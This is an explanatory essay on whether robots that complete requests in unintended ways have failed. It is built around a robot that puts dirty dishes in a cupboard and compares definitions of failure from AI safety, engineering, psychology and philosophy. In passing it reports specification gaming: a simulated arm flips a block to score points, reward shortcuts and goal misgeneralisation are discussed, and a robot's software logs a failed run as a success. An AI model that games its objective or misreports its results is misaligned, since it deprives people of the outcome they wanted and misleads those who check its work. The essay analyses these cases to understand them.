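# Has a robot failed if it completes a task in a way the person did not intend?

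## The question, an example and the terms needed

An *unintended completion* is an outcome that satisfies a request under some reading but either is not what the person meant or came about in a way the person did not mean. Machine-learning researchers have known about such outcomes for years. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported around 60 cases of artificial agents that satisfied the literal wording of an objective without achieving its purpose. The same problem arises with robots that take spoken requests in kitchens and offices, where people leave most of the task unsaid. Whether such a robot has failed depends on the standard used to judge it, and people who argue about these cases often use different standards.

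A person finishes dinner and tells a robot to "clear the table". The robot puts the dirty dishes in the cupboard without washing them and stops when the table is empty. It has broken nothing. Did it fail?

### Four standards

The robot did not fail if we judge it by the *literal request*, meaning the words at face value, because the dishes are no longer on the table. This standard is attractive because anyone in the room can check it without knowing what the person had in mind. But a robot that swept the dishes onto the floor would also pass, so hardly anyone would be content with this standard alone.

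The robot failed if we judge it by the *intended goal*, which is what the person wanted brought about, including limits they left unsaid. The person wanted clean dishes in the cupboard, or perhaps dirty ones beside the sink, and got neither. Requests often leave out part of the goal. *HandMeThat* (2023), a study of how people talk to robots, describes someone preparing fruit for bottling who asks a robot to hand over "that one on the table". The request covers one small step in a larger plan, fetching a knife, and the speaker leaves out the rest partly because they assume the robot already knows it. People also leave limits unsaid. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, point out that most people who see a sleeping baby will fetch things quietly even if nobody adds "without waking the baby". They argue that somebody has to make the limit explicit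 for a robot.

The *specified objective* is what somebody wrote down for the machine to achieve, such as an instruction or a success test. Engineers tend to judge by this standard. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), for example, a robot has solved an instruction if the final state of the scene satisfies a test written for that task. Whoever writes the test decides what it requires. The robot benchmark in *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has two tasks with the same instruction, "Clean the table". In one, the robot passes if two tissues end up on a dustpan. In the other, it passes if some utensils, a cup and a cap end up in a tray. Neither test requires washing. *Solving Service Robot Tasks* (2019), a report by a team from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a competition task in which clearing the dining table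 meant putting plates and spoons in a dishwasher, with extra credit for adding a detergent pod. The robot with the cupboard would pass a test that required only an empty table, but it would fail the dishwasher test. It would also fail the tray test, because the dishes would be in the wrong place whether or not they were clean.

A written test can pass a run that the people who wrote the test think went wrong. *The Robot Household Marathon Experiment* (2020) reports a major failure while the robot was putting a cereal box into a high drawer. The robot's software still counted the run as a success because it had registered no failure that the robot could not recover from.

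Krakovna and colleagues describe an act that two reasonable people would judge by different standards. A simulated arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and it earned points for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face much more easily than stacking would have. This is a good sign, they write, for a researcher who wants to know whether a learning algorithm can find high-scoring behaviour, but a problem for someone who wants stacked blocks.

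The remaining term is the *pursued goal*, the goal that the robot's behaviour was directed at, if it had one (whether robots have goals at all is disputed). If the pursued goal was to empty the table, the robot achieved it. If the goal was to store clean dishes, and the camera system classified the greasy plates as clean, the robot failed even at its own goal, although the plates are in the same cupboard in the same condition.

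*Goal attribution* is saying which goal an agent is pursuing, based on its behaviour, its workings or its own account. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a hypothetical robot that fires at whatever its camera registers as blue. Observers conclude that its goal is to rid the world of blue. When the robot is put in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram, it shoots repeatedly at the hologram, without effect, and leaves the projector alone. The robot is working perfectly as a machine that shoots at blue shapes, and is failing badly only when judged by the goal the observers attributed to it.

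*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) similarly separates three levels of specification, using the example of a robot that moves a mug. The *ideal* specification is what the designer wants, which is the mug in its new place within a certain time and nothing broken. The *design* specification is the stand-in that the designer builds into the system, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong location. The *revealed* specification is what the robot is then seen to do. The first two correspond roughly to the intended goal and the specified objective. However, the mug example has only one person, the designer, while the kitchen example has at least two, since whoever wrote the robot's success test was probably not the person who asked for a clear table. The revealed specification also differs from a pursued goal, because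 it is the behaviour itself, while a pursued goal must be inferred from behaviour that often fits several possible goals.

### Three kinds of unintended completion

In the dishes example, the robot reached *a different end state* from the one the person intended, with the dishes dirty in the cupboard. The flipped Lego block is another example of this.

A robot can also reach *the intended end state by other means*. For example, it might wash the dishes in the bathtub, dry them and put them away. Some owners wouldn't mind, and others would throw the plates out. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They also mention Move 37, which astonished experts and helped the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They place welcome and unwelcome surprises on a single spectrum, with no objective way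 to tell them apart. An unexpected method therefore counts against the robot only if the method was part of what the person wanted.

The robot may also reach *the intended end state with unwanted side effects*. For example, it washes the dishes and puts them away but floods the kitchen floor. Rudner and Toner's clause about not breaking other objects belongs here. The opening example of *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (2023), in which a robot has to tidy a desk that holds a carefully built Lego sports car, may belong here too. Taking the car apart and putting the bricks away would leave a tidy desk. One could call the loss of the car a side effect, call dismantling it the wrong means, or say that a desk without the car was never the intended end state. The classification depends on how much of the world the description of the end state covers.

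The distinction is still useful because the kinds leave different evidence. A photograph of the kitchen and the open cupboard afterwards will show dirty dishes and a wet floor, but it will not show that the robot used the bathtub. A success test that checks only the final scene will miss this too.

All of this assumes that the robot completed something. A robot that drops the first plate and stops has failed by both the literal request and the intended goal. Outside demonstrations, this kind of outright failure is still the usual result. When Nguyen and colleagues tested eight AI systems on everyday tasks that evaluators made up on the spot, with no training for the particular task, no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task.

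### How a robot comes to act on a request

Most robots run a fixed program or follow a remote operator through a narrow routine, as Parada (2026) notes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, so they do not interpret requests. The rest turn requests into movements in broadly three ways, and each can go wrong differently and produce a result the person did not intend, such as dirty dishes in a cupboard.

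The oldest way to give a machine a goal is for a person to write it by hand, as a list of conditions and steps. The machine has only what the person wrote. In *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (2024), ordinary users wrote such goals for a robot that handled dishes. A user could forget the condition that the clean dishes must be on the drying rack before the robot moved them to the cupboard. The robot then had the dish recorded as being on the countertop, did not find it there with its camera, and halted. This result is fairly benign, because a program that had the right locations but left out the washing would have carried on.

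A designer can also train an agent on a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each state or action. Training produces a *policy*, the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, the agent tries actions and the training algorithm adjusts the policy towards those that bring in more reward. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for an empty table and takes off 0.01 for every second spent. Putting the dishes straight into the cupboard takes 40 seconds and scores 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. Washing them first takes 90 seconds in all and scores 0.10. Training will favour the shortcut, and a better algorithm will favour it more reliably. If the designer gives the point only for clean dishes in the cupboard, the shortcut scores −0.40 and washing still scores 0.10.

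A robot trained with a correct reward function can still learn the wrong goal. DeepMind (2022) described *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In the kitchen, this might happen if every dish in training was already clean. "Put clean dishes away" and "put dishes away" would then earn identical rewards, and the two goals would lead to different behaviour only when the robot met a dirty plate.

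The newest approach uses language models. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys robot policies that start from a model trained on web images and text, which engineers then train further to output movements. Such a policy takes camera images *I*, the instruction *ℓ* and the state of the robot's joints *q*, and outputs a short sequence of future actions *A*. Much of the training consists of imitating demonstrations, so the demonstrations strongly influence what the robot does in response to an instruction. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same model separately on 100 demonstrations of each of their two "Clean the table" tasks. The best performer, π0.5, passed all 25 trials of both tasks, sweeping up tissues in one and filling a tray in the other.

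Many systems split the work between two models. A planner reads the images and the instruction and produces an intermediate step *z*, often a short phrase such as "pick up the plate", and a controller turns that step into motion:

- planner: *z* from (*I*, *ℓ*)
- controller: *A* from (*I*, *q*, *z*)

The instruction *ℓ* does not appear in the second line. Once the planner has produced "put the plate into the cupboard", the controller has no access to the request for a clear table or the reason for it. So if a robot of this design misreads the request, we should look for the error in the planner.

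Planners differ in how much they add to what a person asks for. A page on DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* shows "clean the kitchen" broken into clearing the counter, loading the dishwasher and wiping the surfaces, none of which the person mentioned. *Robix* (2025) includes a prompt for another planner, in which a user asks the robot to clean up the table. The prompt lists the permitted kinds of step: put something into something, pick up, navigate, open and close. A robot limited to these could load a dishwasher but could not scrub a plate. In the prompt's example, the robot continues because there are things left on the table, so an empty table would be a natural place to stop.

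Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, call recognising that a task is done one of the hardest challenges in robotics. Their model, which outperformed the others they compared, sorted video frames into five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy.

### Why the verdict matters

Suppose the owner of the cupboard complains and an engineer comes to look. Perhaps the robot has no means of washing a plate, and the remedy is a new skill or a dishwasher. The missing skill explains why the dishes are dirty but not why the robot put them in the cupboard, since it could have left them by the sink.

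If the planner misread the request, a clearer instruction may be enough. One instruction in *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026) tells the robot to inspect the kitchen, clean any item that visibly needs it, put it away and then stop, which covers most of what "clear the table" leaves out. Asking the owner what they meant would also work. Parada describes a new test that measures, among other things, whether a planner requests human help when it is uncertain.

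If the robot was aiming for an empty table because its training rewarded one, more practice on the same reward will not help and may do harm. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm can exploit a slight error in the specification that a poorer one would never find. The engineer has to change the reward. If the reward was right but the robot still learned the wrong goal, the engineer should instead change the set of training kitchens to include some with dirty plates.

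## What counts as failing at a task

An engineer who changes the reward or the training kitchens has already decided that the robot failed. That decision depends on what counts as failure. People have defined failure to capture how we ordinarily talk about goals, to trace breakdowns in machines, and to sort human errors by cause. Their definitions agree that a robot fails if it drops a plate and gives up, but differ on whether it fails if it puts dirty dishes in a cupboard, mainly because they define failure relative to different people's goals.

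### Trying, succeeding and failing

The most explicit definitions come from *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, by Hobbs and Gordon, two computer scientists at the University of Southern California. They use first-order logic to write down the inferences that ordinary people draw about goals. They study people's beliefs about how they think, and leave the actual workings of the mind to psychologists.

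They start with an agent *a* that has a goal *g*, where *g* is a state or event that may or may not come about. If the agent believes that doing *s* would bring about *g*, it will normally come to want *s* as well, and *s* is then a subgoal of *g*. The belief can be false. In simplified notation, the three definitions are:

- try(*a*, *g*) ⇔ goal(*a*, *g*) ∧ for some *s*: subgoal(*s*, *g*, *a*) ∧ *a* does *s* because *s* is a subgoal of *g*
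- succeed(*a*, *g*) ⇔ try(*a*, *g*) ∧ *g* occurs ∧ the trying causes *g* to occur
- fail(*a*, *g*) ⇔ try(*a*, *g*) ∧ *g* does not occur

To try is to do something because you think it will help bring about your goal. You succeed if your trying brings about the goal, and you fail if you try and the goal does not occur.

The word "because" in the first line rules out actions that help with a task but were done for another reason. Hobbs and Gordon imagine that Pat wants to meet Chris and drives to a grocery store, not knowing that Chris is shopping there. The drive may lead to a meeting, but Pat was not trying to meet Chris by driving there. Similarly, a robot that leaves plates in a sink of soapy water only because the counter is full has not tried to wash them, even if they come out cleaner.

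By these definitions, the robot that put the dirty dishes in the cupboard succeeded if its goal was to empty the table, because it moved the dishes for that purpose and moving them emptied the table. If its goal was to put clean dishes in the cupboard and it mistook the dirty ones for clean, it tried and failed.

Some cases fall between succeeding and failing. Hobbs and Gordon describe a student who studies for a final exam and scores zero, but passes the course because the professor gives everyone an A as a political protest. The student achieved the goal of passing, but not because of the studying. Hobbs and Gordon call this lucking out. The robot would luck out if it was aiming for clean dishes but put dirty ones away, and a housemate then found them, washed them and put them back.

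How much of this is luck depends on what we count as the cause. Hobbs and Gordon treat the cause as whichever of the things that had to happen people regard as central in the context, but they do not define the word. If the robot had stacked the plates beside the sink and the housemate had washed them there, one person might credit the robot with getting the dishes clean and another might credit only the housemate.

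The definition of failing also has no deadline. Read strictly, it implies that the robot no longer counts as having failed if the housemate washes the dishes a week later, because there will then have been clean dishes in the cupboard. The theory can express goals with deadlines, so we can easily fix this by saying that the goal was clean dishes in the cupboard by bedtime.

The definitions allow a robot to succeed by a method the person did not intend. If its goal was clean dishes in the cupboard and its trying brought that about, it has succeeded even if it washed them in the bathtub. It has failed only if the goal included washing them somewhere else. Side effects are harder to classify. Hobbs and Gordon allow for goals of preserving a situation, such as keeping the kitchen floor dry, and for violations of those goals. But a robot that floods the floor without having tried to keep it dry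 has not failed at that goal in their sense, although it has violated it, because failing requires trying.

### An agent can fail only at a goal it has

One consequence matters more than the rest. If an agent fails at *g*, it tried to achieve *g*, and if it tried to achieve *g*, then *g* was its goal:

fail(*a*, *g*) ⇒ try(*a*, *g*) ⇒ goal(*a*, *g*)

An agent therefore cannot fail or succeed, in this sense, at a goal it never had. If the robot was aiming only for an empty table, it did not fail at cleaning the dishes, even if the owner wanted them clean.

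By these definitions, however, the owner did try and fail, using the robot as the means. The owner wanted clean dishes in the cupboard, asked the robot to clear the table because that seemed a way to get them, and did not get them.

The owner and the robot might have failed together if they shared a goal. According to Hobbs and Gordon, a group shares a goal when its members all believe that the group has it, and believe that the others believe it too. It follows that each member has the goal individually. The owner and the robot can therefore have shared the goal of clean dishes only if the robot had that goal itself, so the answer still depends on what the robot was aiming for.

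People usually explain failure without asking this question. Gordon and Hobbs (2017), in *Causes of Failure*, observe that people rarely analyse a failed plan in depth and instead fall back on a few familiar explanations, such as that the person lacked the skill or needed a little more time. Anyone who gives either of these explanations assumes that the plan was meant to achieve what did not happen. For example, lack of time explains why the dishes are still dirty only if the robot was going to wash them.

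One could fairly object that ordinary English uses "fail" more loosely than this. We say that someone failed to lock the door when they never thought about the door, and a student who never opens a book can fail the course without having tried to pass it. An owner who complains that the robot "failed to wash the dishes" is using the word in this way, and I think most listeners would accept the complaint. But this use of the word needs a standard from outside the robot, such as what the owner had good reason to expect. Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque's definition of common sense also refers to achieving practical goals, so it raises the same question of whose goal counts.

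### What the robot is for

Hobbs and Gordon supply an outside standard by defining function in terms of an agent's goals. People build complex artifacts to achieve goals. A car is for moving people from place to place, and its steering wheel contributes by directing the car. Roughly, a behaviour *e* is a function of a thing *x* if some possible agent would have *e* as a goal. Because the agent can be hypothetical, Hobbs and Gordon can also talk about the function of a tree's parts, by imagining an agent whose goal is for the tree to grow and reproduce, and even about a volcano whose "goal" is to erupt.

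We can judge a robot by this standard without deciding whether it has goals of its own. If the robot's function is to serve an owner who wants clean dishes, it fell short of that function by putting dirty ones away. Daniel Dennett also argues that whether a machine has made an error depends on what the machine is for.

However, the definition is too permissive to settle the matter alone. A host whose guests are at the door may want the dirty dishes out of sight, and relative to that goal, the robot worked perfectly. People are unlikely to disagree about the function of a volcano, but a household robot's manufacturer, programmer and owner may want different things from it. We have to choose one of them before we can use the robot's function to judge whether it fell short.

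Hobbs and Gordon also call a component *intact* if it has no property that would stop it from fulfilling its function. A camera that cannot tell a greasy plate from a clean one is not intact if its function is to sort the plates. But the dishes may still be dirty even if every part of the robot is intact, for instance because nobody gave the planner any reason to include washing.

### Deviation from correct functioning

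Engineers usually define failure without mentioning the machine's goals. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, adopt Brooks's definition of a failure as a degraded state of ability that makes a system's behaviour or service deviate from "ideal, normal, or correct functionality". An *error* is a system state that can lead to a failure, and a *fault* is whatever causes the error. In their example, poor lighting is the fault and a face-recognition problem is the error. In the kitchen, a dim lamp could be the fault, a greasy plate recorded as clean could be the error, and the dirty plate in the cupboard would be the failure.

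This definition works well when something has gone wrong inside the robot. When nothing has, the robot's behavior can fit one of the three adjectives but not another. Putting dirty dishes away is not *ideal*, but it may be *normal* if this model of robot does it every evening. Whether it is *correct* depends on whether the owner or the person who wrote the robot's success test decides what correct means. The phrase "degraded state of ability" also doesn't fit a robot that never had the ability to wash a plate, because it has not lost any ability.

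Honig and Oron-Gilad read the definition broadly, including perceived failures and unexpected behaviour, because people sometimes mistake deliberate but odd behaviour for a malfunction. On that reading, an owner's surprise could be enough to make the cupboard a failure. I think this is too broad for the present question. Washing dishes in the bathtub would be a failure in one household and not in the next, and even a welcome surprise such as AlphaGo's Move 37 would seem to be a failure. The broad reading makes more sense for Honig and Oron-Gilad's purpose of helping untrained users notice and deal with problems with robots, because a user who wrongly believes the robot has malfunctioned still needs help.

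Honig and Oron-Gilad divide failures into *technical failures*, which come from hardware or software, and *interaction failures*, which come from uncertainties in dealing with the environment, other agents and people. If nothing in the robot is broken, the dirty dishes would be an interaction failure. Researchers had paid little attention to these. Honig and Oron-Gilad found 52 studies of how users experience and handle robot failures, and almost all the errors in them were technical. A few studies looked at robots that violated social norms, and none looked at human errors.

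The definition in Diab, Pomarlan and colleagues (2021), in *FailRecOnt*, is about a single task rather than the whole system, and it uses the robot's own expectations as the standard. They designed it so that a robot could reason about its failures and recover from them. They call success and failure "perspectival", meaning that these are labels an agent uses to evaluate its results. An expected transformation is a triple:

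⟨*S*ᵢ ; *Act* ; *S*𝒻⟩

Doing an action in a given starting state should lead to a final state that meets certain conditions. The action succeeds if the final state meets those conditions. It fails if the final state is incompatible with everything the robot expected the action to lead to.

A robot that expected an empty table and got one has succeeded by both this definition and Hobbs and Gordon's. But Diab and colleagues' test depends only on the final state, so a robot would also have succeeded if somebody swapped its plates for clean ones on the way to the cupboard. Hobbs and Gordon would call that robot lucky. Diab and colleagues' formal definition also counts an action as a failure only if the robot knows that the result differs from what it expected, so the robot that took greasy plates for clean ones fails only when it notices the grease.

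That sounds odd as a definition of failure, but it is a reasonable rule for deciding when to try again, since a robot cannot respond to a mismatch it has not detected. Diab and colleagues give the example of a robot that presses the button on an unplugged blender. Pressing the button again will not help, so the robot needs to work out why the blender did not start. The owner of the dishes cares about whether they are clean, and can see the grease even if the robot has not detected it.

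### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists who study human error use a more detailed vocabulary, and its standard terms come from James Reason. *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a University of New Mexico course for health workers, gives his 1990 definitions. An error occurs when a planned sequence of activities does not achieve its intended outcome, for reasons other than chance. *Slips* and *lapses* are failures to carry out or remember the planned actions, whether or not the plan was good. *Mistakes* are failures of judgement or inference in choosing an objective or the means to achieve it.

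Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* gives medical examples of slips, lapses and mistakes. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney problems has made a mistake, because the action went as planned but the plan was wrong.

Slips, lapses and mistakes can all end with dirty dishes in a cupboard. A robot might plan to load the dishwasher but load the cupboard next to it (a slip). It might plan to wash the plates, forget that step after an interruption and put them away (a lapse). Or its plan might not include washing them at all (a mistake). The owner finds the same dirty plates each time, but the first robot needs better control of its arm, the second needs better memory and the third needs a better plan.

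Unlike Hobbs and Gordon, Reason makes an exception for chance. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes his example of a person struck down in the street by returning space debris, who has made no error. By Hobbs and Gordon's definition, that person has still failed to get where they were going, because they tried and did not arrive. If the robot is heading to the sink and a dog knocks it over, the robot has also failed without making an error.

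Reason's definition of a mistake includes the "selection of an objective", so an agent can carry out its plan flawlessly and still go wrong by choosing a bad objective. Hobbs and Gordon, by contrast, count any agent that achieves its goal as successful. The robot that aimed for an empty table might have made the sort of mistake Reason describes.

But calling the objective bad requires a standard. If the robot's further aim was to give the owner what the owner wants, an empty table was a poor objective, and the robot made a mistake in pursuing that aim. If the robot had no aim beyond the empty table, we are judging its objective by the owner's aims. In his later chapter, Reason asks whether there was an intention, whether the actions went as planned and whether they achieved the desired outcome. These questions lead to a more lenient verdict on a robot that wanted only an empty table, because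 the answer to each is yes.

### The shopping list

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked what we should correct when words and results do not match. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, quotes the passage from her book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The man's list is an order if his wife wrote it, and an expression of his intention if he wrote it himself. If the list includes butter and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective has written "butter" and the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. Michael Thompson writes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Anscombe (1998) that the shopper corrects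 a mismatch by changing the basket, and the detective by changing the list.

A kitchen robot may have all three kinds of list. The owner's request is an order, the robot's plan is something like an intention, and its log is a record. The robot that aimed for an empty table was asked to clear the table, planned to move the plates to the cupboard, and logged that the table was clear. When it stops, all three lists match what happened, so Anscombe's comparison reveals no mistake.

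This is because Anscombe's shopper has a complete list. Suppose his wife had written "something to spread on bread", wanting butter, and he had bought margarine. The basket would match the list, but she would still not have what she wanted. We could blame her for writing a vague list or him for not thinking about what she usually buys. Comparing the basket with the list does not tell us who is at fault. Most requests to robots are more like this list than like Anscombe's.

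The opposite of Anscombe's verdict holds for reward functions. If a robot learns from its reward to put dirty dishes away, the designer rewrites the reward. This is like the shopper changing the word on the list, but it is sensible here because the reward is both an order to the robot and the designer's attempt to describe what people want. A description should change when it is wrong.

Anscombe adds the condition that the mismatch must be the only thing wrong. Frost mentions Anscombe's case of a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He comes home without any, but we would not say that he made a mistake in performance. A robot ordered to load the dishwasher in a kitchen without one is in the same position.

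Frost also discusses whether a mistake in performance always comes from a false belief, as the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone holds. Anscombe's counterexample is a person who says "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. Frost defends her with a case of clumsiness, in which someone knows exactly where the button is but stubs a thumb on the side of the machine. Similarly, a robot could have an accurate record of every plate in the kitchen and still drop one, so a broken plate does not prove that the robot misunderstood anything.

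Whether a robot has failed also depends on whether it has finished. Frost points out that a shopper who still needs butter halfway round the shop has not yet made a mistake, but could not seriously say "I haven't finished yet" after leaving without it. Similarly, a robot that has put dirty plates in the cupboard might be clearing every surface before it starts washing. Our robot stopped when the table was empty, which is the evidence that it was not going to wash the plates.

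### How observers judge a robot that did the wrong thing

Two experiments suggest that people's reactions depend on what seems to have gone wrong, and not only on whether the robot completed the task. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a disposable water bottle in the trash. They assigned each person at random to one of eleven conditions. In one, the robot simply succeeded. In five, it went wrong:

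- slip: the gripper did not open, and the robot pushed the bottle instead of picking it up
- lapse: the robot moved towards the bottle and froze for 15 seconds
- thermos mistake: it put a reusable thermos in the trash instead of the bottle
- stapler mistake: it put a stapler in the trash
- marker mistake: it put a marker pen in a mug

In the other five conditions, the robot went wrong in one of these ways and then succeeded in the same video. Afterwards, everyone watched two more videos in which the robot succeeded.

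Before each video, participants bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot's success or a coin toss, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Violette and colleagues combined the bet and the rating into a score for perceived reliability. At confidence 4, a bet on the robot scored +4 and a bet on the coin scored −4. The average change in score after the first video was as follows.

| What the robot did | Went wrong only | Went wrong, then succeeded |
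|---|---|---|
| Slip | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Marker in mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Stapler in trash | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Thermos in trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Succeeded at once | n/a | +1.31 |

People lost the most confidence in the robot that could not pick up the bottle and hardly any in the robot that threw away somebody's thermos, even though the thermos video arguably has the worst outcome, because the bottle is still on the table and a useful object is in the trash. A robot that smoothly moved the wrong object still showed that it could move objects. One participant who saw the stapler video wrote that the robot was clearly capable but might not pick up the right item.

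The evidence for these differences is weak. The groups that saw only a failure had about 26 to 30 people each, and the standard errors were between 0.8 and 0.9 points. After correction for multiple tests, the comparison of the five failures did not meet the significance threshold Violette and colleagues set (q = 0.068, against 0.05). They found much stronger evidence that success matters. On average, scores rose by 1.12 when the first video contained a success and fell by 1.64 when it did not. After the two further successes, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3.

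Of the 26 people who saw only the thermos go into the trash, 42% (about 11) called it a success. They were asked whether the robot had moved "the plastic water bottle" into the trash, so some may have mistaken the thermos for the bottle. They may also have judged by a looser standard, on which any drinking container would do. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that observers can disagree about whether a robot completed a very simple task, even when they have a clear instruction and a video of the attempt.

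After watching the marker video, by contrast, some participants thought the robot was disobedient rather than incapable. Perhaps this is because putting a pen in a mug is a sensible thing to do on its own, so the robot looked as if it was doing another job. Someone who calls the robot disobedient is assuming that it had a different goal.

A person operated the arm in every video, but the participants did not know this. By Hobbs and Gordon's definitions, whoever put the thermos in the trash succeeded, because the goal was to stage a failure. The labels describe how the behaviour looked rather than what caused it. Violette and colleagues also use them differently from Reason. They count handling the wrong object as a mistake, while Reason's chapter lists misidentifying an object under slips and lapses, with the example of a train driver who sees a red signal as green. If a robot acting on its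 own had misidentified the thermos as the bottle, Reason would class the error with the slips and lapses.

The bets also paid out according to what the experimenters counted as success, so participants had a financial reason to predict the experimenters' judgement and set aside their own.

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, kept the bad outcome the same and changed the explanation for it. Their 44 participants, mostly Dutch students, each carried out two simulated military missions on a computer, led by a virtual partner that could detect explosives. The partner was a human soldier for half of the participants and a four-legged robot for the other half. During each mission an explosion went off a few metres ahead, and the partner later explained why. In one mission it said it had failed to advise the participant correctly because its sensor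 was too weak. In the other it said it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time, knowing that this exposed the participant to danger.

Participants rated the partner from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and integrity. They gave these ratings before the explosion, after it and after the explanation.

| Rating | Explanation | Before | After explosion | After explanation |
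|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Perceived ability recovered somewhat after either explanation. Perceived benevolence recovered completely when the partner blamed its sensor and fell further when it said it had chosen speed. Kox and colleagues found no difference between the human partner and the robot.

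In Hobbs and Gordon's terms, the partner with the weak sensor tried to keep the participant safe and failed, while the partner that chose the quick route may well have achieved its goal. Participants forgave the failure more readily. An owner might similarly mind a robot with a bad camera less than one that was never trying to get the dishes clean.

We should be cautious about this study's results because the sample was small and an experimenter in the next room controlled both kinds of partner. The two explanations also differed in more than the goal they revealed. Only the partner that blamed its sensor said "I failed", and Kox and colleagues suggest that participants may have heard this as an apology. Some participants blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it.

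### The definitions applied to the dishes

In both columns of this table, the dirty dishes are in the cupboard and the robot has stopped. The columns differ only in what the robot was aiming for.

| Definition | Aimed for an empty table | Aimed for clean dishes, took greasy plates for clean |
|---|---|---|
| Trying and failing (Hobbs and Gordon) | Succeeded | Failed |
| Function of an artifact (Hobbs and Gordon) | Fell short, if the owner's goal sets the function | Fell short, if the owner's goal sets the function |
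| Deviation from correct functioning (Honig and Oron-Gilad) | Failed if the owner decides what is correct, but not if a test for an empty table does | Failed, because of an error in recognising the plates |
| The robot's own expectations (Diab and colleagues) | Succeeded | No failure until the robot notices the grease |
| Slips, lapses and mistakes (Reason) | A mistake if it chose its objective badly, otherwise no error | A slip, because it misidentified the plates |
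| Anscombe's shopping list | No mistake in performance: the result matches both the request and the plan | A mistake in performance, which a mistaken belief explains |

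## When a failure is one of common sense

An owner who finds greasy plates in the cupboard will probably say that the robot has no common sense. This complaint goes beyond saying that the robot failed, because it also gives a cause. It implies that the robot lacked something almost every adult has, and that the plates would otherwise be clean. That is true of only some robots that put dirty dishes away.

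### Whose goals common sense serves

*Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2021) defines common sense as the ability to effectively use everyday knowledge, gained from experience, to achieve ordinary practical goals. Brachman and Levesque stress "ability" because they think AI researchers have spent decades supplying machines with facts, such as that you must be near something to pick it up. A machine could store millions of these facts, correctly answer whether a wheelbarrow weighs more than a grizzly bear, and still put a greasy plate on a clean shelf.

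The definition leaves open whose practical goals count. If the robot's goals count, and it was aiming only to empty the table, it may have shown no lack of common sense, since it knew that plates fit in cupboards and used that knowledge. If the owner's goals count, the robot did badly, because anyone who wanted clean dishes would have remembered that people had just eaten off these.

Brachman and Levesque give some support to each reading. They complain that older reasoning programs were "fact calculators", whose conclusions mattered only to the person pressing the buttons, and they want researchers to study common sense in systems that have goals and drives. This suggests that the agent's own goals count. But they also conclude that self-driving cars lack common sense from mistakes that look silly to people, without first asking what the cars were aiming for.

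We rarely have to choose between judging other adults' common sense by their goals and judging it by ours, because we assume they want roughly what we would want. When that assumption is wrong, we make a different complaint. If a teenager hides dirty plates in the cupboard to get back to a game sooner, most parents would call this lazy. They would not explain that plates need washing, because the teenager already knows that. This is a reason to judge common sense by the agent's own goals, and to use another name for the fault when those goals are wrong.

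### Having knowledge and using it

If a guest at a party asks a robot waiter for wine and the robot sees a dead cockroach at the bottom of the glass, it should not pour the wine. A cleaning robot that meets a cat should not run it over, sweep it up or put it away on a shelf. Davis and Marcus give these examples in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, where they treat common sense mainly as knowledge of the world and the ability to draw inferences from it. Someone who has run out of lettuce does not consider cutting up a polyester shirt for the salad, because they know what shirts are and can infer that nobody could eat one.

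The two accounts differ on a robot that has the relevant knowledge but does not use it. Suppose a robot's planner answers, when asked, that the plates are dirty and that dirty plates do not belong in a cupboard. The robot then puts them in the cupboard. It has the knowledge and has drawn the inference, which is what Davis and Marcus emphasise. It may still lack common sense as Brachman and Levesque define it, because they require the agent to apply its knowledge at the right time.

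People do much of what they do each day by rote, and Brachman and Levesque think they turn to common sense when something unusual interrupts the routine. A robot that has put away hundreds of clean plates is also following a routine. A greasy plate will interrupt that routine only if some part of the robot's software treats grease as unusual.

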